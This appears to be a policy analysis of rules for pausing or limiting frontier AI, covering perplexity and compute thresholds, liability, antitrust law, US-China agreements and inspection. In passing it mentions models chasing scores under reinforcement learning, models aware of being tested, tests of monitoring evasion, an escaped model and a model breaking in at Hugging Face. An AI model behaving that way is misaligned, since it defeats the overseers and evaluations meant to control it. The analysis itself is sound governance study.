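A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130 and 140. The problem may be growing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

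Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A company trying to stay within a limit would want its model to predict the test text badly. It could leave similar text out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later. Scores are hard to compare even among honest companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a phrase a probability of 1/64. If one treats the phrase as one token, its perplexity is 64. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Companies could fix this by measuring the loss per character on a common text, but differences in their training data would still affect the result.

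His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, models with more pretraining did somewhat better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan warned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

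These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but OpenAI wants to combine it with other evaluations, and Pachocki had himself noted that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without any change in its perplexity. Kaplan prefers a combination of general benchmarks run after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a company uses a model to build its successor. This would be harder to game than a single number, but companies would have more to negotiate and more ways to disagree about whether one of them had crossed the limit.

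Another option, which Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety work and serving customers. Companies would then have a reason to relabel their research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, even if that sometimes includes harmless projects.

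### Limiting general ability or one dangerous ability

Most company frameworks set a separate threshold for each danger, but OpenAI's new proposal would limit a model's general ability. A general limit could protect people from dangers nobody has thought to list. It is also a good fit for the risk of losing control of a model, which may depend on how capable the model is overall.

But nobody can derive a general limit from a threat model, the way Karnofsky derived his tripwires. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Models might therefore reach a limit of 0.70 long before or long after they gain a dangerous ability. A small model trained mainly on biological data could also be dangerous even if it predicts ordinary text or code badly. Biden's executive order set a much lower compute threshold for biological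 models, and a general limit would probably need a similar exception.

The two kinds of limit also call for different safeguards. A company can respond to a biological threshold by filtering a narrow class of questions while still selling the model for everything else. A general limit would hold back the whole model, including its use in medicine or mathematics, until monitoring improved. Sceptics would find that harder to accept than a distant threshold, because the leading companies might reach the limit in six months and would then have to hold back their models even if the danger never appeared.

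### Why antitrust law may stand in the way

Competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a simple agreement among rivals to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint delay on the grounds that competition makes AI unsafe.

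The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common test or safety standard against any harm to competition, so developing one is relatively safe. A joint promise not to train models past a certain point is riskier, because customers would have to wait longer for better products. Each company may legally decide on its own to slow down, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as something companies could adopt individually. But if rivals publicly invite each other to stop at the same point and then do so, a court might infer that they had an agreement.

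Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Taking part in a White House ceremony doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but states and customers could still sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general would first have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose.

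Permission under antitrust law would make an agreement lawful, but it wouldn't make anyone join the agreement or keep to it. Executives could also use safety meetings to divide up customers or keep out a newcomer. A narrow exemption could cover limits, tests and safeguards but exclude prices and customers, and government lawyers could attend the meetings. European competition law would still apply to companies that sell in Europe. If Congress imposed the limit, the companies would need no agreement. They can lobby for such a law together because antitrust law generally doesn't cover joint appeals to the government.

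### How far American companies could slow down

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei thinks that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants to widen the lead with stricter controls on chip exports, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one.

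Estimates of the American lead vary. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. If ChinaTalk is right, Amodei's limit on slowing down is too strict. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get every model they learn from six months later, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

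This argument is weaker if Chinese developers can steal models or methods before release. Holding back finished models also doesn't address Amodei's main worry, AI speeding up research inside the companies. Limiting that research is the option that would shrink the lead.

Qian doubts that the United States will ever consider its lead large enough to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large it would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. A promise to slow down once the lead is large enough is therefore an if-then commitment without a defined condition, so a government can always postpone keeping it.

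### Frontier safety policies in China

Chinese companies have published little about which test results would make them stop development or release. The three Seoul signatories without a framework were Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. They promised measures such as red-teaming but set no capability thresholds.

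The closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, with "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It shows that Chinese researchers think about thresholds in much the same way, but it doesn't bind the companies that build China's leading models.

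Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the public. Congress has not given American officials this power. The Chinese assessments focus on content, especially politically sensitive content. China could add tests for dangerous abilities to this process without creating a new approval system, though the process doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

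### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the US government announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called a hotline. The channel could help one country warn the other about an escaped model, but it doesn't require either country to test or delay anything.

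Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

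Without a written text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means that a person approves every strike or only that a person switches the system on. Either government could later deny having promised anything. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Xi and Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a written version of Bessent's point would concern how armies use AI and would not limit what companies may build.

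### Checking that others comply

Outsiders already struggle to check one company's promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run the company says it delayed, or will see the run begin. Embedded evaluators could confirm both dates if Anthropic let them see its plans. To verify a common limit, China and the United States would both have to accept similar evaluators, although each fears that the other would use them to steal its methods.

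Amodei suggests that the two countries begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI improving itself could come later. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because checking compliance would be extremely difficult. Inspectors would need to see much more to check some of the narrower agreements than others.

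| Agreement | What inspectors would need | A simple way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No help with biological weapons | Access to the released model | Give weapons scientists a separate model without filters |
| Testing before release | The results, and a chance to repeat the tests | Test a weaker version than the one on sale |
| A limit on perplexity | The pretrained model, and a secret text to test it on | Show the inspectors an older model |
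| A speed limit on self-improvement | Research logs, computing records and access to staff | Move the work to a secret data centre |

Inspectors could partly check the last two by monitoring chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each advanced chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock.

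This method works best when dangerous progress requires enormous training runs, which are hard to hide. Kaplan's figures make that requirement less certain. If companies can build leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and most of the improvement comes after pretraining, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller collections of chips and learn far more about what each was used for.

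## Would another trigger work better than a capability test?

In 2026 Oliver Habryka and Holden Karnofsky argued over whether if-then commitments had been a mistake. Karnofsky had posted *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, on LessWrong, the online forum Habryka runs. In the comments, Habryka called if-then commitments "dead" and the effort spent on them a huge waste.

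As Habryka tells it, people worried about AI had to choose around 2023 what to ask of governments. They could have argued that AI was already advancing too fast and asked for measures to slow it immediately, such as limits on the computing power used in training. Instead, about 60% of the field's money and talent, by his estimate, went into plans to act later. These plans combined tests to show when a model had become dangerous with promises to respond when it did. Habryka thinks they failed because nobody has worked out how to connect a capability evaluation to policymaking. Liability for harm, taxes on chips and a halt to building data centres need no such test, and he would judge them by how much they slow AI now. (He was less keen on licensing, which he guessed would backfire.)

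Karnofsky agreed that governments had shown much less interest in slowing AI than he had hoped, but he thought this was worse news for people who wanted an immediate pause. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice contain significant parts of the if-then idea, while calls to pause had made no progress. He also objected that Habryka was comparing one specific policy with every measure that might slow AI down. He thought testing models and adding safeguards had done better whether the comparison was between two specific policies or two broad approaches.

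They disagreed less about when to stop than this suggests. Karnofsky thought a global pause in 2023 would have prevented a lot of useful safety research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. Habryka thought a short pause would not have achieved much in itself, and would have supported one mainly to make later pauses more likely. Ideally, he wanted development to stop at about the level of ability he expected models to reach in early 2027. Since he saw no chance of organising a global pause by then, he favoured stopping as soon as possible.

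### What has happened since

Habryka is still right about the law, since no legislature has named a test result that stops a release. President Trump's June 2026 order attached no consequence to its test, and the Commerce Department did not rely on a capability evaluation when it forced Fable 5 off the market that month. By August, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials were willing to intervene directly after all, but they used their own discretion instead of the measures Habryka had listed.

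He was too pessimistic about companies and draft laws. He had written that no company had signed up to if-then commitments, and that the few that did anything similar regretted it. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run after finding that a model might have reached a threshold in the company's own framework. Several bills in Congress would now let officials or a judge block a model based on what testers find. Dario Amodei's November outline for legislation comes even closer to a classic if-then commitment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), its fifth rule would let the government block a model's training or use if the model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

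Congress has not passed Habryka's preferred measures either. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to a committee.

The limits of the new laws weaken Karnofsky's case, as he had already conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The laws require companies to have something like a safety policy, but none comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in stated circumstances. Even the European duty to hold back a model depends on the company's own definition of acceptable risk. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same discussion that the company policies, which he had supported, were meant to work by becoming regulation, and that he now considered this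 "extremely unlikely".

Karnofsky's explanation is that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, supports him. Modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, and the strictest ones failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and none of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. Illinois's compulsory audit is a partial exception to the pattern. If Karnofsky is right, a duty to pause will be among the last requirements to become law, and a company that drops its own promise to pause makes such a law harder to pass.

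### Did company policies help to bring regulation?

Habryka's complaint contradicts Paul Christiano's 2023 prediction, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, that company policies would make effective regulation more likely. He argued that legislators could see which precautions were practical and improve on them step by step. Critics would have a specific text to criticize, and the public would get used to the idea that AI development might need serious precautions. He did not know whether governments would agree to a conditional pause even with evidence of danger, but he thought good safety standards would improve the chances.

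The policies have clearly influenced regulation. Eleven other companies followed Anthropic, by GovAI's count, and legislators in several places built on their frameworks. It is less clear that the resulting rules are effective, since a company can still write a weak framework and follow it.

New York is the hardest case for Christiano's prediction. Governor Hochul had the legislature's ban on unreasonably risky models replaced with language from California's law. Without that ready-made alternative, she might have accepted a stricter rule or vetoed the bill. The prediction would look much worse if she turned out to have been willing to sign the ban.

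### What else could set off a rule?

| Trigger | What sets it off | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A model's results | Hard, and often inconclusive | Test weakly | Dangers nobody tests for |
| Compute | Operations used in training | Fairly easy, once there are rules for counting | Train on a larger model's output | Small but capable models |
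| Company size | Yearly spending on AI | Easy | Split the spending among subsidiaries | Dangerous models from small developers |
| Liability | Harm that has already happened | The harm is often obvious, but its cause may not be | Have too little money to pay | Disasters too large to compensate |
| Rules on uses | A listed use, such as hiring | Depends on how broadly the law defines the use | Describe the use differently | Harm during training or testing |
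| Ban on superintelligence | Human-level ability or better at many tasks | Hard, because it needs a capability test | Understate the model's ability | Dangerous models below that level |

### Computing power

Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take. A duty based on compute can begin before the model exists, and the model can't avoid triggering it by hiding what it can do. A law could also use compute to cap training, as Habryka wanted. Karnofsky saw roughly no political interest in caps, only in using compute to decide who has to report.

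The computation used to train a model is harder to count than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* whether a developer should include computation spent on generating artificial training data, repeating part of a run that crashed, or trying a technique that didn't work. If models learn continuously after release, running them might count as training too. Each question has several reasonable answers, and companies would prefer the ones that keep them below the threshold.

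Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a second with 4 × 10^25. The second model may inherit much of the first one's ability, but its own training falls below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" and notes that the Frontier Model Forum's counting recommendations allow it. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but New York's legislators removed that provision in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

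A fixed threshold also covers more models as computation gets cheaper. No model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose the figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will probably be well behind the frontier. But Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below the threshold. A rule based only on compute would be hard to defend if one of those Claude models proved to have a catastrophic ability.

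The EU's threshold is more flexible. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission can designate smaller models or change the threshold. Maldonado wants CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. But officials would then need a capability test to decide which models the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

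### Company size

Ball, who later advised the Trump administration, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Company accounts are easier to check than a model's abilities, but the main argument for regulating companies rather than models is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold. It might combine a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology with a weaker model that has it. Rules for the whole company can cover all of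 this, and nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines change much less after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

A developer might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among several companies. This would be easy to spot because the United States has only about five to ten frontier developers, and banking and labour law already have ways of treating such companies as one.

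Small companies are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. An attack carried out with help from a start-up's model would be strong evidence against relying on size alone.

### Liability

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so nobody has to measure a model's danger in advance. Habryka describes it as a fairly direct tax on AI development that is heavier for more capable systems. A developer knows its own model better than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Liability can also cover harms that nobody thought to test for, and it applies to developers of any size. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take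 reasonable care led to a critical harm.

This incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster and its developer is worth $500 billion. Society's expected loss is $50 billion. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

1% × $500 billion = $5 billion.

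An $8 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth its price to society, but the developer would save money by going without it.

Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which chatbot the attacker used, or whether it provided anything that textbooks didn't. Even if courts held developers liable without proof of carelessness, victims would still have to show that the model contributed to the attack.

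Liability would fail badly if the first serious accident were also a catastrophe, because no earlier lawsuits would have taught developers what to fix.

Liability can be combined with testing. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's November outline, companies would remain liable even when they followed the new safety rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that obeying a federal law should not give a company immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company's October draft bill also preserves state common law on liability, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If compliance were a complete defence, companies would have more reason to follow the rules but less reason to do more than they require.

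### Rules on uses

A government could instead regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, without regulating developers. This suits harms that depend on the setting, since a model that is harmless for drafting poems can be unfair when used to assess mortgage applications. Maldonado would keep such rules as a separate layer of regulation for discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data.

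Rules on how AI is used can affect far more people than rules on developers. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, banking or healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that posting a job advertisement on social media could have triggered both requirements, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

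Use-based rules do little about catastrophic risks. A terrorist will ignore them, and a model can do damage before it has any customers. The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest evidence against relying on such rules for frontier models, because no customer had used the model that broke in.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and begun reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's Senate office, lists penalties of up to 20 years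 in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

An if-then commitment assumes that some safeguard would be good enough. If nobody can control an AI more capable than its makers, no safeguard would be enough, and developers shouldn't build such an AI whatever the tests show. Banning it might also spare officials from judging models individually. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think judging models individually is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in the future. They warn that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

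The ban also depends on a capability test. Sanders's office defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Officials would have to choose the tasks and decide which humans to compare the AI with. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means roughly human-level ability. Depending on how officials read the definition, the ban might have covered Astra, which went on sale the day Sanders announced the ban, or it might cover nothing for years. The ban is in effect an if-then rule with a harsh consequence, since the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

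The temporary pause would not need a test to begin, although Congress would have to define "advanced" AI, perhaps by compute or company size.

Amodei's main objection to stopping is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Even so, proof that another country was secretly building superintelligence would weaken the case for an American ban more than anything else.

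### Choosing whom to test, then acting on the result

Compute and company size are weak indicators of how dangerous a particular model is, but they are useful for choosing which developers to examine. Most current proposals use them this way. An easily checked number determines who must test, and the test result helps determine what happens next. Anthropic's June framework starts with compute and either revenue or research spending, then adds mandatory testing and a government power to block models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The FRONTIER Act works similarly. So do the state laws, except that they let each company decide what a bad result should lead to.

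An example with invented numbers shows the advantage. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Large developers make 65 of the models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. A test costs $2 million, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| | Test every model | Test only large developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion | $130 million |
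| Dangerous models caught | 16 | 12 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | 98 | 5 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 14% | 71% |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 8 |

Limiting the tests to large developers saves a lot of money and makes a flag much more informative, because a larger share of the tested models are dangerous. If the first step selects a large developer whose model is harmless, the developer usually loses only the cost of a test. But five dangerous models go untested. Congress could cover some of them by requiring tests from any developer that passes either a compute or a spending threshold, or by letting officials designate smaller models, as the EU does. Liability would still apply to the rest.

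The two-step design also reduces the incentive to avoid looking for danger, because a large developer has to test regardless of what it expects to find. The developer still benefits from a weak test, which is a good reason to involve independent evaluators and to treat a missing or inadequate test as grounds for action.

Someone must also decide which results lead to which consequences. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found that the FRONTIER Act gives the government very strong powers to write rules, while Anthropic's October draft gives it almost none. He allowed that weaker powers might make sense to someone who feared a president would use strong ones against a company the president disliked.

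Anthropic's June framework would have the government review the thresholds that determine who must test at least once a year, and eventually replace compute with measures of ability, because the company expects the computation needed to build a dangerous model to fall. But changing who must test can't make up for a bad test. If the test in the example caught only 20% of dangerous models, it would find 3 of the 15 that large developers made, and the other 12 could go on sale with official approval.
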